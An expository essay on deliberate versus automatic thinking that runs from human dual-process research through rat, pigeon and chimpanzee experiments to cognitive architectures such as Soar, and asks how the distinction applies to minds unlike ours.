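# Deliberate and automatic thinking in minds built differently from ours

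## What separates deliberate from automatic thinking in people

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways. Deliberate thinking goes in controlled steps and takes effort. Someone multiplying 38 by 7 in their head has to keep the partial results in mind and more or less stop doing anything else. Automatic thinking runs once something triggers it, with little attention or control. An adult who can read cannot look at a street sign and decide not to read it. The idea is much older than the experiments. William James separated association from what he called true reasoning, and Freud distinguished primary from secondary processes. Modern psychologists use many names for the two kinds, most commonly System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2, where 1 is always the automatic kind.

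Theories of deliberate and automatic thinking grew out of experiments on people, who can follow instructions and afterwards describe what they did. Whether the distinction also applies to a pigeon or a computer program depends on what separates the two kinds of thinking, and psychologists agree about that far less than popular accounts suggest.

### An easy sum that people get wrong

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents springs to mind. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat, at a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the pair would come to $1.20. Call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so

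x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

The psychologist Shane Frederick included this puzzle in his 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test, along with two others that work the same way. (In one of them, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? Day 24 is tempting, but the answer is day 47.) On the usual account, an automatic process produces the answer of ten cents, and a deliberate one has to correct it. To do this, the person must notice that the first answer needs checking and then hold it back long enough to work out another, and anyone who fails at either step will say ten cents.

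The test is a rough measure of deliberation, because the answer alone does not show how a person reached it. Solving it takes some skill with numbers as well as a habit of reflection, so a wrong answer may only mean weak arithmetic. By published estimates, between 44 and 51 percent of research participants had seen the test before, and someone who remembers "five cents" can answer correctly without deliberating.

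### Making a process automatic in the laboratory

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, got around that difficulty by producing an automatic process and measuring it as it formed. A companion paper, with Schneider as first author, reports the basic results. Subjects searched for letters and digits. At the start of each trial, they saw the memory set, which was one to four characters to look for. Twenty frames then flashed by in succession, each with up to four characters at the corners of a square. On half of the trials, one frame contained a target, which was a character from the memory set; all the other characters were distractors. The load was the number of characters to remember multiplied by the number in a frame, so four to remember and two in view made a load of eight.

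Consistency mattered most. Under consistent mapping, characters used as targets were never used as distractors. A subject might, for example, look for digits among consonants on every trial. Under varied mapping, targets and distractors came from one pool, so the letter J could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

With varied mapping, performance depended heavily on load. The results fitted a model in which the subject compares one item in memory with every character in the frame, then does the same with the next item, stopping at a match. In the model, each comparison and each switch between items takes time. With consistent mapping, load made almost no difference, and the hardest consistent condition was still easier than the easiest varied one. Schneider and Shiffrin called the serial process used with varied mapping "controlled search" and the process used with consistent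 mapping "automatic detection".

Digits and consonants are familiar categories, and other laboratories had found that searches across such categories became nearly load-free after very little practice. The earlier result might therefore have come from the categories rather than the training. To check, Shiffrin and Schneider ran the task again with consonants only, nine from the first half of the alphabet against nine from the second. Four new subjects looked for four letters at a time, with two letters in each frame. At first, with 200 milliseconds per frame, they caught just over half of the targets. After 1,500 trials they caught about 90 percent, and their false alarms had fallen from about 12 percent to about 3 percent. The experimenters then cut the time to 120 milliseconds, and after 600 more trials the subjects were catching about 82 percent. The experimenters estimated that someone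 searching item by item would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well. The subjects reported that they rehearsed the memory set with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then stopped being aware of doing so. Practice had turned a step-by-step procedure into something more like a reflex, a change that some computer programs imitate by turning their own steps into rules.

Then the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters and told the subjects they had done so. The subjects performed worse than complete beginners. They had taken about 900 trials to reach 90 percent the first time, and they took about 2,100 to get back there. Another experiment used people who had spent about 20,000 trials searching only for digits among consonants, or only for consonants among digits. When the experimenters swapped targets and distractors, the rate at which these people detected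 both targets in a trial dropped from about 80 percent to about 20. All of them had predicted that the change would make no difference, and the result dismayed them. The same change of characters did no harm in the varied condition, where they already had to search item by item.

The last series of experiments tested whether people can ignore what they have learned to detect. Subjects searched one diagonal of the square, under varied mapping, and were told to ignore the other. Ordinary characters on the other diagonal did not distract them. But when a target from their earlier consistent training appeared there at the same time as the real target, hits fell from 84 percent to 62 percent. Subjects in the training experiments also reported that their target letters jumped out at them from the pages of books, and one would not try to read for an hour or more after a session.

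Shiffrin and Schneider based their definitions on these results. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that needs the person's attention each time it runs. People can manage only one such sequence at a time without interference, but they can easily set it up, change it and apply it to something new. An automatic process is a learned sequence that nearly always follows its trigger, without active control or attention. It takes long training to acquire and is hard to suppress or change. They admitted that "automatic" might be slightly too strong a word, since unpublished evidence indicated that people keep some control over detection even in consistent tasks.

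A process can also be load-free without practice. Hambrick (1998), in *Schneider and Shiffrin (1977)*, a summary of the first paper, points out that detecting simple visual features also seems not to depend on attention, and that on some accounts this ability is innate. So a process that takes little attention now may never have been deliberate.

### From two systems to two types

Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. His System 1 is quick and effortless, and constantly produces impressions. His System 2 is slow, and he calls it lazy because it mostly accepts those impressions. In the bat-and-ball problem, people who answer ten cents get that answer from System 1 and don't use System 2 to check it. Kahneman told his readers that the two systems were characters in a story and didn't correspond to two places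 in the brain, but many readers still took them for parts of the brain.

*The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016), a master's thesis that argues against dual-process theory, lists the standard contrasts between the two types of thinking. Type 1 processes are supposed to be associative, parallel, automatic, unconscious, fast, undemanding, tied to context, old in evolution and common to many species. Type 2 processes are supposed to be rule-based, serial, controlled, conscious, slow, demanding, abstract, recent in evolution and unique to humans. No single experiment established all of these contrasts. Theorists in different fields each added what they had noticed.

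In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013), two of the theory's leading defenders, proposed separating the features that define the two types of process from those that merely tend to accompany them. By definition, a Type 2 process supports hypothetical thought and needs working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates whatever they are currently thinking about. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs when its trigger appears and does not need working memory. Evans and Stanovich treated the other features commonly attributed to the two types, including speed and consciousness, as correlates. They also preferred to speak of types of process because "System 1" suggests a single system, while the processes that run without working memory are varied, from face recognition to the habits of an experienced driver.

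Hypothetical thought requires what Stanovich calls decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. In the bat-and-ball problem, one can check the tempting answer by supposing that the ball costs ten cents and working out what would follow. The check goes wrong if one confuses this supposition with one's beliefs about the actual price. Keeping the two separate while reasoning from the supposition takes effort and relies on working memory.

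In their account, Type 1 processes produce a default answer, and the person acts on it unless Type 2 processing intervenes. The new definition also covers cases that did not fit the old list. Speed is a useful sign in the laboratory but a bad definition, since a forgotten name may surface slowly and without effort an hour after someone has given up trying to recall it, while a good mental arithmetician can deliberate in a second or two.

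### Do the features go together?

The most damaging objection is that the features attributed to each type of thinking do not vary together. Sorensen frames this in terms of natural kinds, classes about which one can make many reliable generalisations. Mammals are such a class, unlike pets. If Type 1 and Type 2 are natural kinds, then knowing that a process is unconscious should give us good reason to expect it to be associative too. But some processes combine features of both types. Sorensen borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Samuels: people judge the size of an Arabic numeral in about a fifth of a second and cannot help doing it, even though such numerals are a recent invention by evolutionary standards. He also cites implicit racial attitudes, which several studies suggest are unconscious yet follow rules. A theorist can accommodate one such case by dropping a feature from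 the list, but if most of the features have exceptions like these, few will remain.

Social psychologists had reached a similar view by a different route. John Bargh divided automaticity into four separable components: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. In a 2006 review, Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer advised researchers to examine each feature separately instead of inferring one from another. In 2018, David Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody had shown that the features align at all. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on this dispute, lists mixed cases: processes that people cannot control but that still use up capacity, and processes that begin without intention but that people can stop. A single feature can also be divided, as when a person is conscious of making a choice but not of how an unnoticed cue influenced it.

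The founding experiments also include a case that was automatic in some respects and controlled in others. When an old target appeared on the diagonal that subjects had been told to ignore, it drew their attention involuntarily and took time away from their search. Yet they had little trouble withholding the response to it.

Evans and Stanovich accept much of this. They say that critics have treated dual-process theories as a single generic theory, and that a theory isn't refuted when correlates it never made part of its definition fail to occur together. That is logically correct, but if speed, consciousness and the rest are optional, calling a process Type 1 supports few predictions about it, and prediction was the attraction of having types. Sorensen adds that some of the correlations that do hold are nearly uninformative, because being fast is part of what people mean by "automatic".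 The commentary *A Case Study* (2013) recounts how the theories have also changed with the evidence. These changes are partly ordinary scientific progress and partly a retreat.

A second group of critics thinks that one kind of process is enough. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer hold that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from applying rules. Because rules vary in difficulty and people vary in how much capacity they have to spare, judgments fall along a continuum. On this "unimodel", a snap judgment that a confident speaker must be an expert differs only in degree from a careful reading of the speaker's evidence. Evans and Stanovich answer that people can deliberate more or less thoroughly, but that this is variation within Type 2. They add that finding rules on both sides shows little, since almost any computation can be described as following a rule. Their own case rests on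 experiments that interfere only with deliberate thinking. When people have to reason under time pressure or while keeping something else in mind, their logical accuracy falls and they rely more on what they already believe. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, objects that a model in which a default answer stands unless further processing changes it looks very much like the unimodel.

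Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also argue for one kind of process, but on different grounds. They hold that reasoning is a form of intuition about reasons. A person sees immediately, without further argument, that one claim supports another, and a long argument is a series of these intuitions. In their view, the ability serves mainly to persuade other people and to judge what they say. This account is plausible for single steps but explains less about how people connect them, because a person has to keep the earlier steps in mind while looking for the next, and that takes working memory. The title *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* amounts to a compromise in which the steps are automatic but connecting them is not. If so, there may be one kind of step used in two ways, and much of the dispute over whether there are one or two processes is about whether to count the kinds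 of step or the ways of using them.

Wim De Neys and Bence Bago had people answer the bat-and-ball problem twice, first against a deadline and with a second task occupying their memory, then again with as much time as they wanted. Many of those who ended with the correct answer, five cents, had also given it at the start. This fits poorly with the textbook account, in which people need deliberation to get the right answer. In a 2023 article, De Neys argued against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. He proposed instead that several intuitions compete. When one is much stronger than the others, the person goes along with it, but when two are close in strength, the person feels uncertain and starts to deliberate.

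The journal published 34 commentaries, which varied widely. Some challenged the evidence against exclusivity, some doubted that a feeling of uncertainty triggers deliberation, one judged the flaws of dual-process theory fatal, and another defended a simpler division between long-term knowledge and short-term control. The experiments don't contradict the 2013 definition, since Evans and Stanovich had already called it a fallacy to equate Type 1 with error and Type 2 with correctness. But they do undermine the habit, common well outside psychology, of treating a correct answer to a tricky question as a sign of deliberation, because with enough practice at algebra, "five cents" can become as automatic an answer as "ten cents".

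The philosopher Ellen Fridland argues that people wrongly slide from "automatic" to "mindless", and that expert performance shows why this is a mistake. Years of deliberate practice have shaped what an expert does without thinking, and the expert's current aims continue to shape it. Similarly, nobody plans eye movements one by one, but someone looking for a set of keys moves their eyes in a pattern that makes sense for finding keys. Her argument is compatible with Evans and Stanovich's definition, which leaves intelligence out. But it counts against interpreting the 1977 results to mean that all automatic processes ignore a person's goals. People detected a trained letter almost regardless of their current goals, but goals seem to influence an athlete's trained movements or a searcher's glances much more.

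### Four criteria

A handful of features survive, each real and testable, but they don't necessarily occur together. Evans (2008) grouped the attributes in the literature into four categories, "somewhat arbitrarily" by his own account. The four criteria below are a different sorting, which none of the psychologists above proposed. It is meant only to let us ask the same questions about a person, a rat and a program.

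A process is effortful if it runs one step at a time, takes longer when there are more steps, and interferes with other tasks. The standard example is varied-mapping search, where performance worsened as the load grew.

A process is flexible if it changes at once when the goal or the facts change. Swapping the two sets of letters tested this. Subjects with 2,100 trials of training could not act on the new instruction immediately, the way a beginner can.

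People have access to the contents of their deliberate thinking, meaning that they can hold them in mind, report them and use them for other purposes. They rely on working memory for much of this. Global workspace theory, a theory of the brain, explains this access by a limited store whose contents become available to many specialised processes at once. People can also have access to the result of a process without having access to its steps. For example, well-trained subjects knew that a target had appeared but could no longer describe how they had looked for it.

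**Agency** means that the thinker does the thinking, for reasons, rather than it merely happening inside them. This is the hardest of the four to test. It concerns the whole person rather than a part of the brain (philosophers call this the personal level), and reaction times don't measure it directly.

Hypothetical thought, the other half of Evans and Stanovich's definition, falls under both flexibility and access, since it means holding a supposition and using it without being bound by it. Several features on the older list are left out here. Evolutionary age doesn't apply to a program, and De Neys's results rule out correctness as a marker. Consciousness is left out because nobody knows how to test for it in a machine, but access covers the part of it that shows up in behaviour.

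In the 1977 experiments, search under varied mapping meets all four criteria. Automatic detection fails the first two. It partly meets the access criterion, because subjects have access to the result but not the steps. It mostly fails the agency criterion, because subjects had chosen to take part and to look for letters, but not to have their attention drawn to the diagonal they were told to ignore.

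The four criteria often go together in people partly because three of them depend on working memory. Working memory is small, so a person has to take the steps of a long calculation one at a time, which makes deliberation demanding. It also holds the new instruction that lets someone change course at once and the intermediate results they can report afterwards. When practice or an unusual task lets a process partly bypass working memory, we would expect mixed cases of the kind Melnikoff and Bargh point to.

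A mind with other components need not show the same pattern. An ordinary chess program examines millions of positions before it moves and plays worse with less time, so it meets much of the criterion that deliberate thinking takes time and effort. But it may have no way to report why it preferred a move, or to play for a draw unless a programmer alters it. An animal might change its behaviour the moment a food loses its value and be unable to report anything. Someone could also build a machine that prints a list of steps while another part of it settles the answer, so that it only appears to have access to its own reasoning. Interference between tasks is strong evidence of deliberate thinking in a person, who has one working memory to share between them, but much weaker evidence in a computer whose owner can add more memory. So each new kind of mind has to be tested on all four questions,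 because a yes to one is weak evidence about the others.

### Some terms for neural networks

Several of the systems to which people now apply the distinction are neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which sets how much that input counts, and adds up the results. A training procedure sets the weights. It runs the network on very many examples, measures how far the output is from what the designers want, and adjusts all the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy. A language model is a neural network that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces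 one token per forward pass and adds that token to the text before the next pass. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer.

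## Rats, pigeons and apes: testing for deliberation without speech

A rat cannot say why it pressed a lever, so psychologists who want to know whether it had a goal design experiments in which having one would change what it does. Usually they let the animal learn something, alter one fact, and watch whether its behaviour changes straight away. Sometimes they instead give several species the same task and compare how they learn it.

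### Spoiling the reward

Hungry rats soon learn to press a lever that delivers food, but psychologists long disagreed about what the rats learn. Edward Thorndike thought that the reward strengthens a link between the situation and the response, so the rat presses when it sees the lever. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learns that pressing produces food, and presses because it wants food. Both accounts predict the same behaviour while the rat still wants the food, but once it stops wanting the food, only Tolman's account predicts that it will press less (Drummond and Niv, 2024).

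Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their experiment. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then fed the rats pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several rounds, the rats ate fewer pellets. A control group also got pellets and injections, but at separate times, so these rats had no reason to connect the two. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

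The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that the pellets now tasted disgusting. If they had, Thorndike could have explained a drop in pressing as a bad result weakening the link. To press less without that experience, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty. The rats whose pellets had been followed by illness did press less than the control group.

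More training changes the result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that moderately trained rats respond less when the reward loses its value, while overtrained rats don't. Bouton (2021) writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that an overtrained rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would reject if offered. In one common method, about 360 rewarded responses are enough to produce this effect. Psychologists call the early behaviour goal-directed and the later behaviour habit. On this reading, Tolman was right about the first stage of training and Thorndike about the second.

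Brain damage can separate deliberate from automatic behavior. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still press less for a spoiled reward even after overtraining. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, keep pressing even after only moderate training. This is better evidence for two processes than the training effect alone, because a single process that slowly became rigid would not obviously produce both results.

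Goal-directed behavior in rats falls somewhat short of reasoning, though. Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single bout of illness, thirsty rats kept pressing for sucrose unless they were allowed to taste it again before the test. They apparently had to discover by tasting that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla then found a drop in responding without any re-tasting, which led Balleine and colleagues to test whether it mattered how close an action was to the reward. Sixteen rats had to perform two actions in order, a lever press and a chain pull, to get sucrose. After the illness, they did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. Balleine and colleagues think that cues close to food influence the nearer action directly, while the earlier action depends on a value that the rat has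 to learn by experience.

### Looking ahead and looking up

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) restated the distinction in terms of reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from rewards. A model-based chooser has a map of what each action leads to and what each result is currently worth. When it has to act, it follows the map forward to compute a value for each action, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through possible moves. A model-free chooser stores one number for each action in each situation, which sums up how much reward has followed that action in the past. It chooses by looking up these numbers and has no record of what the reward was.

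Suppose a lever gives an animal pellets worth 10 and a chain gives it sugar water worth 6. The animal trains for a long time, and then illness makes the pellets worthless to it.

| Chooser | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, before | 10 | 6 | lever |
| Model-based, after | 0 | 6 | chain |
| Model-free, before | 10 | 6 | lever |
| Model-free, after | 10 | 6 | lever |

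The model-based chooser switches before it has pressed the lever even once more. The model-free chooser can only change its stored number by acting and seeing what happens. A simple rule for this is

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

If each press now brings a reward of 0, the lever's stored value drops from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, falling below the chain's value after the third press. In the rat experiments, pressing a lever that gives no pellets would lower its stored value in the same way, but it would do so equally in the control group. So stored values alone cannot explain why the rats with spoiled pellets press less than the others.

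A brain would keep the inflexible method mostly because looking ahead takes more computation with each added step. With two possible actions at every step, there are 32 different sequences of five steps and 1,024 of ten, while looking up a stored number takes the same amount of computation however far away the reward is. Looking ahead also adds some error at each step. But it makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the map immediately affects every value that depends on it. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates how uncertain each method is and uses the more certain one. In their account, the brain relies on the map early in training. Later the stored values become more certain, and the brain uses them for actions some way from the reward.

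In their simulations, pressing the lever became a habit, while entering the food tray, which is one step closer to the food, stayed goal-directed. Rats seem to show the same pattern, although the researchers admit that this evidence is less persuasive. Real rats with two actions and two different rewards stay sensitive to a spoiled reward even after extensive training, so a rat in the example above would probably switch to the chain in practice. According to the theory, this is because the animal spreads its experience over more actions and situations, which leaves the stored values less certain.

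The amount of training matters less than this account might suggest. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on, and after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded responses they still pressed less for a spoiled reward. Whether a habit formed depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when they could earn a reward during every tone, but not when they could earn one during only half of the tones, even though the experimenters had matched the number of rewards. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to its actions once the reward becomes predictable. Dickinson had earlier proposed that habits form when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it gets.

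Neither idea explains every result. When the cue was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable, and Bouton says he doesn't fully understand why. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking their fill. But the predictability idea does fit the 1977 letter searches, where detection became automatic only under consistent mapping. Habits are also easier to undo than the word implies, since moving the rat to a different box or giving it unexpected rewards can bring back goal-directed behaviour.

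Judged by the four criteria, the moderately trained rat is clearly flexible, unlike the overtrained rat. The experiments don't measure effort, which only the theory addresses. The rat has some access to what it knows about the pellet, since it can use that knowledge in a new situation. It also has minimal agency, since it acts because it wants something.

### The trouble with habits in people

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in humans, made between 2011 and 2016. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist, with a separate signal and pedal for each side. Some students practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student so, and kept showing both signals. Someone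 acting from habit should have kept pressing at the harmless signal. On average, responses to it fell by 74 percent, compared with 2 percent for the signal that still warned of a shock, and the amount of practice made no reliable difference.

A second version used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. The effect of training came close to significance (p = 0.062), but the pattern didn't support the theory, because the people with the most practice were if anything more flexible than those with half as much. A faster game with imaginary coins, in which some signals had appeared 160 times and others 32, didn't produce the effect either. Nor did two attempts to repeat the one published experiment that had found it in people. In that experiment, participants who trained for three days kept responding for a snack they were already full of.

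The training may have been too short, with only 160 repetitions compared to the thousands of trials in the letter searches. Or people may have formed a habit that never showed, because those who have just heard that a signal is harmless can hold that fact in working memory and stop themselves.

The test also cannot distinguish a strong habit from difficulty pursuing goals, since either could make a person keep responding for a worthless reward. De Wit and colleagues think their failures favour the second explanation for people with compulsive disorders, whom researchers had often described as having overactive habits. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related doubt about an earlier test, in which people's knowledge of the outcomes could have produced responses that looked habitual. So a failure to adjust is weaker evidence of an automatic process than the rat experiments suggest.

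### Sorting stripes

J. David Smith, Gregory Ashby and their colleagues tested whether an animal can find a rule. The learner sorted discs filled with stripes, which varied in width and tilt, into two categories and got feedback on whether each choice was right.

In the rule-based task, only one feature matters. Discs with narrow stripes might belong to category A and discs with broad stripes to category B, whatever their tilt. In the other task, called information integration, both features matter together. If width and tilt each ran from 0 to 100, a disc might belong to A whenever its tilt was the larger number. Hardly anyone could put this rule into words, since it compares an angle with a width. People learn it by getting a feel for which discs look alike. On a graph of width against tilt, the second task is the first one turned by 45 degrees, with the categories as far apart as before.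 A learner with no preference for single features should therefore find both tasks equally hard.

People learn the rule-based task faster, often quite abruptly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* tracked their accuracy in blocks of six trials and found that it jumped to the criterion of 83 percent, or five out of six, and then stayed there. The jump appears when one plots the results backwards from the moment of success. This method has a serious known limitation, but the paper reports that the jump survives a check for it. Macaques showed a similar advantage on the rule-based task, but pigeons did not. *Categorization*, a review of this research, describes an experiment with eight birds on each task, in which the two groups learned at the same speed and reached the same level.

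According to *Mechanisms of object recognition*, many researchers explain this with two learning systems. One relies on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, and learns slowly from its errors. The other relies on the prefrontal cortex and uses working memory to test hypotheses. Capuchin monkeys show the same split between the tasks as people and macaques, but rats and pigeons do not. This has led to the proposal that only primates have the second, rule-based system.

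A difference in learning speed is weak evidence that an animal tests hypotheses. An animal could learn the rule-based task faster merely because it can attend to width and ignore tilt, without ever trying out a rule. *Categorization* takes the pigeons' result as a sign of weak selective attention. Selective attention may be necessary for testing hypotheses, but it isn't the same thing, and a single learning process with adjustable attention would also learn the rule-based task faster.

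Even in people, decades of research have not settled whether success at learning rule-based and information-integration categories comes from the same behaviour or from different behaviours. In *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Roark and Chandrasekaran (2023) investigated this by having the same individuals learn both kinds of category.

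The line between primates and other animals also looks doubtful. *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches* reports some evidence that zebra finches can learn analytically when they sort speech sounds, and warns against treating pigeons as typical birds. Crows and some parrots do about as well as primates on various other tests.

Learning speed isn't one of the four criteria. The two-system account implies that rule learning meets two of them, cost and access, because it assigns rule learning to working memory. For the monkeys, though, this is an inference from human behavior. The pigeon results show no sign of a second process, but they don't rule one out.

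### Chimpanzees and the stone in the box

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is probably the closest that animal research has come to hypothetical thought, in which a supposition is kept separate from belief. The researchers worked with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the basic game, food was in one of several containers. The chimpanzee got a clue, chose a container, got another clue and could then change its choice.

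*The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) describes the five experiments. In the first two, chimpanzees got one strong clue to where food was, such as the rattle of food in a shaken box, and one weak clue, such as crumbs nearby. They usually changed their choice when the strong clue came second and pointed elsewhere, but kept it when the weak clue came second. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko that "many other animals would pass this test".

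The third experiment used three containers, with strong evidence for one, weak evidence for another and none for the last. When the experimenters removed the container with strong evidence, the chimpanzees chose the one with weak evidence, so they had kept track of more than their first choice. In the fourth experiment, hearing the same rattle from a container again did not make the chimpanzees more likely to choose it.

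In the hardest test, chimpanzees heard something rattle in one box, saw a trail of peanuts leading to another, and chose the rattling box. When the experimenter took a stone out of it, they switched to the other box. Philosophers call this kind of information an undercutting defeater because it removes support for one belief without supporting another. The stone weakened the rattle as evidence of food in the first box but didn't show that the food was in the second. Across the experiments, the 20 animals made the choice that the evidence supported about 80 percent of the time, and by Engelmann's count about 18 of the 20 followed the expected pattern.

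*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a version with 22 chimpanzees that shows they don't just avoid a box once someone has taken something out of it. Sometimes the experimenter took out a stone and sometimes a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the animals saw what looked like food through blurry glass and then learned either that it was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or that the screen was clear. They switched much more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen.

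So chimpanzees respond to undercut evidence. Whether they think about evidence is harder to say. Engelmann told Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he finds the behaviour very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. But a fairly simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose there are two boxes, the food is equally likely to be in either, one box in ten also contains a stone, and both food and stones always rattle. When the first box rattles, the probability that it holds the food rises from 0.5 to

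0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

When a stone comes out of the box that rattled, the probability that it holds food drops back to 0.5, since the stone would have rattled whether or not there was food. A trail of peanuts is then enough to tip the choice to the other box. The calculation involves food, stones and noises, but not beliefs or reasons. An animal that did something like this would have an impressively good model of what makes boxes rattle, but it would not need to reflect on its own thinking.

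The chimpanzees do well on flexibility, and they keep several pieces of information available for later use, which is most of what access can mean without language. Nobody measured whether the task gets harder when they have something else to remember, so we don't know whether it takes mental effort. They are better candidates for agency than the rats because they seem to drop a belief when the reason for it no longer holds.

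### Is deliberate thinking uniquely human?

The traditional claim is that Type 2 thinking is unique to humans. Rats would already disprove this if Type 2 meant any behaviour that adjusts at once when the value of a result changes. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a rat may use a map of consequences without ever treating a possibility as merely possible. But the claim then depends entirely on hypothetical thought, and the chimpanzees make it harder to maintain that only humans have this ability, because they kept a second-best option in reserve and returned to it when the evidence for the first one collapsed.

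Language is the obvious remaining difference between human and chimpanzee reasoning. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and did not take part in the research, told Scientific American that the chimpanzees seem to have a rather complex awareness. But he said it is unclear how an animal without language could represent something like "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". They may think mostly in pictures. Hanna Schleihauf thinks the difference lies in conversation, because people ask each other for reasons and give them. Engelmann similarly regards social rationality as a further level that only humans reach.

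Chimpanzees may also have a little of that. In another experiment in the 2026 abstract, a chimpanzee saw a competitor choose the opposite container and could tell whether the competitor had seen any evidence. It changed its choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only it did. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and taking account of what someone else has seen is still far from arguing with them. Spoken argument seems to be uniquely human, but it is narrower than deliberate thinking.

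## Soar and CLARION: programs that turn deliberate steps into rules, and the reverse

Soar and CLARION are hand-written programs that convert between deliberate and automatic thinking in opposite directions. Soar works out an answer in steps, then stores a rule that gives the same answer at once. CLARION first learns a skill by trial and error, then derives explicit rules from it. Psychologists have to guess the steps behind a chimpanzee's choices, but researchers can inspect every step in these programs, including the change from one kind of thinking to the other.

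Soar and CLARION are cognitive architectures. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes an architecture as the fixed machinery that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, whatever the task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom had a first version of Soar running in 1982, and researchers still build on it.

### What Soar does when it gets stuck

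Soar keeps its knowledge in if-then rules and its current situation in a working memory. It runs in decision cycles. In *Soar* (1986), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom divide each cycle into two phases. In the first, all rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel, until no rule has anything left to add. Some of these rules add preferences, for example that one move is better than another. In the second phase, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to make a single choice. Newer descriptions divide the cycle into more phases. *CogRec* (2025), which presents a recommendation program built on Soar, lists five: input, propose, select, apply and output.

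Soar carries on as long as the preferences settle each choice. It reaches an impasse when two moves tie, rules contradict each other, or it has chosen an action that it has no rule for carrying out. Firing more rules won't end the impasse, because every rule that matches has already fired. Soar therefore sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, adds a description of the problem to working memory, and runs the same decision cycle on the subgoal.

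Laird and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board. The player slides tiles into the empty space until they are all in the right places.

```
start        goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

From this start, the 6 can slide down, the 5 can slide left or the 7 can slide right. Suppose Soar has rules for making moves and for scoring their results, but none for choosing between moves, so the three moves tie. In the subgoal, Soar tries each of them on a copy of the board in working memory. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile where it belongs, −1 if it takes a tile from where it belongs, and 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after. Sliding the 6 down scores 1, and the other two moves score −1 because the 5 and the 7 are already in place. Soar therefore slides the 6.

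In the published trace, Soar makes three decisions about the tie, one to create the subgoal and two to set up a comparison. Scoring the first move takes six more. Soar chooses to score it, creates a second subgoal because no rule gives the score directly, sets up the puzzle and the board again (two decisions), tries the move, and adopts the resulting position. If the other two moves also take six each, the whole choice takes 22 decisions, including the final one to slide the 6.

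Soar uses chunking to avoid repeating the same impasse. Whenever a subgoal produces a result, Soar stores a new rule that gives this result directly. The first rules it learns here supply the scores, and a later one supplies the choice.

| | Setting up the comparison | Scoring three moves | Choosing | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chunking | 3 | 18 | 1 | 22 |
| With rules for the scores | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
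| With a rule for the choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

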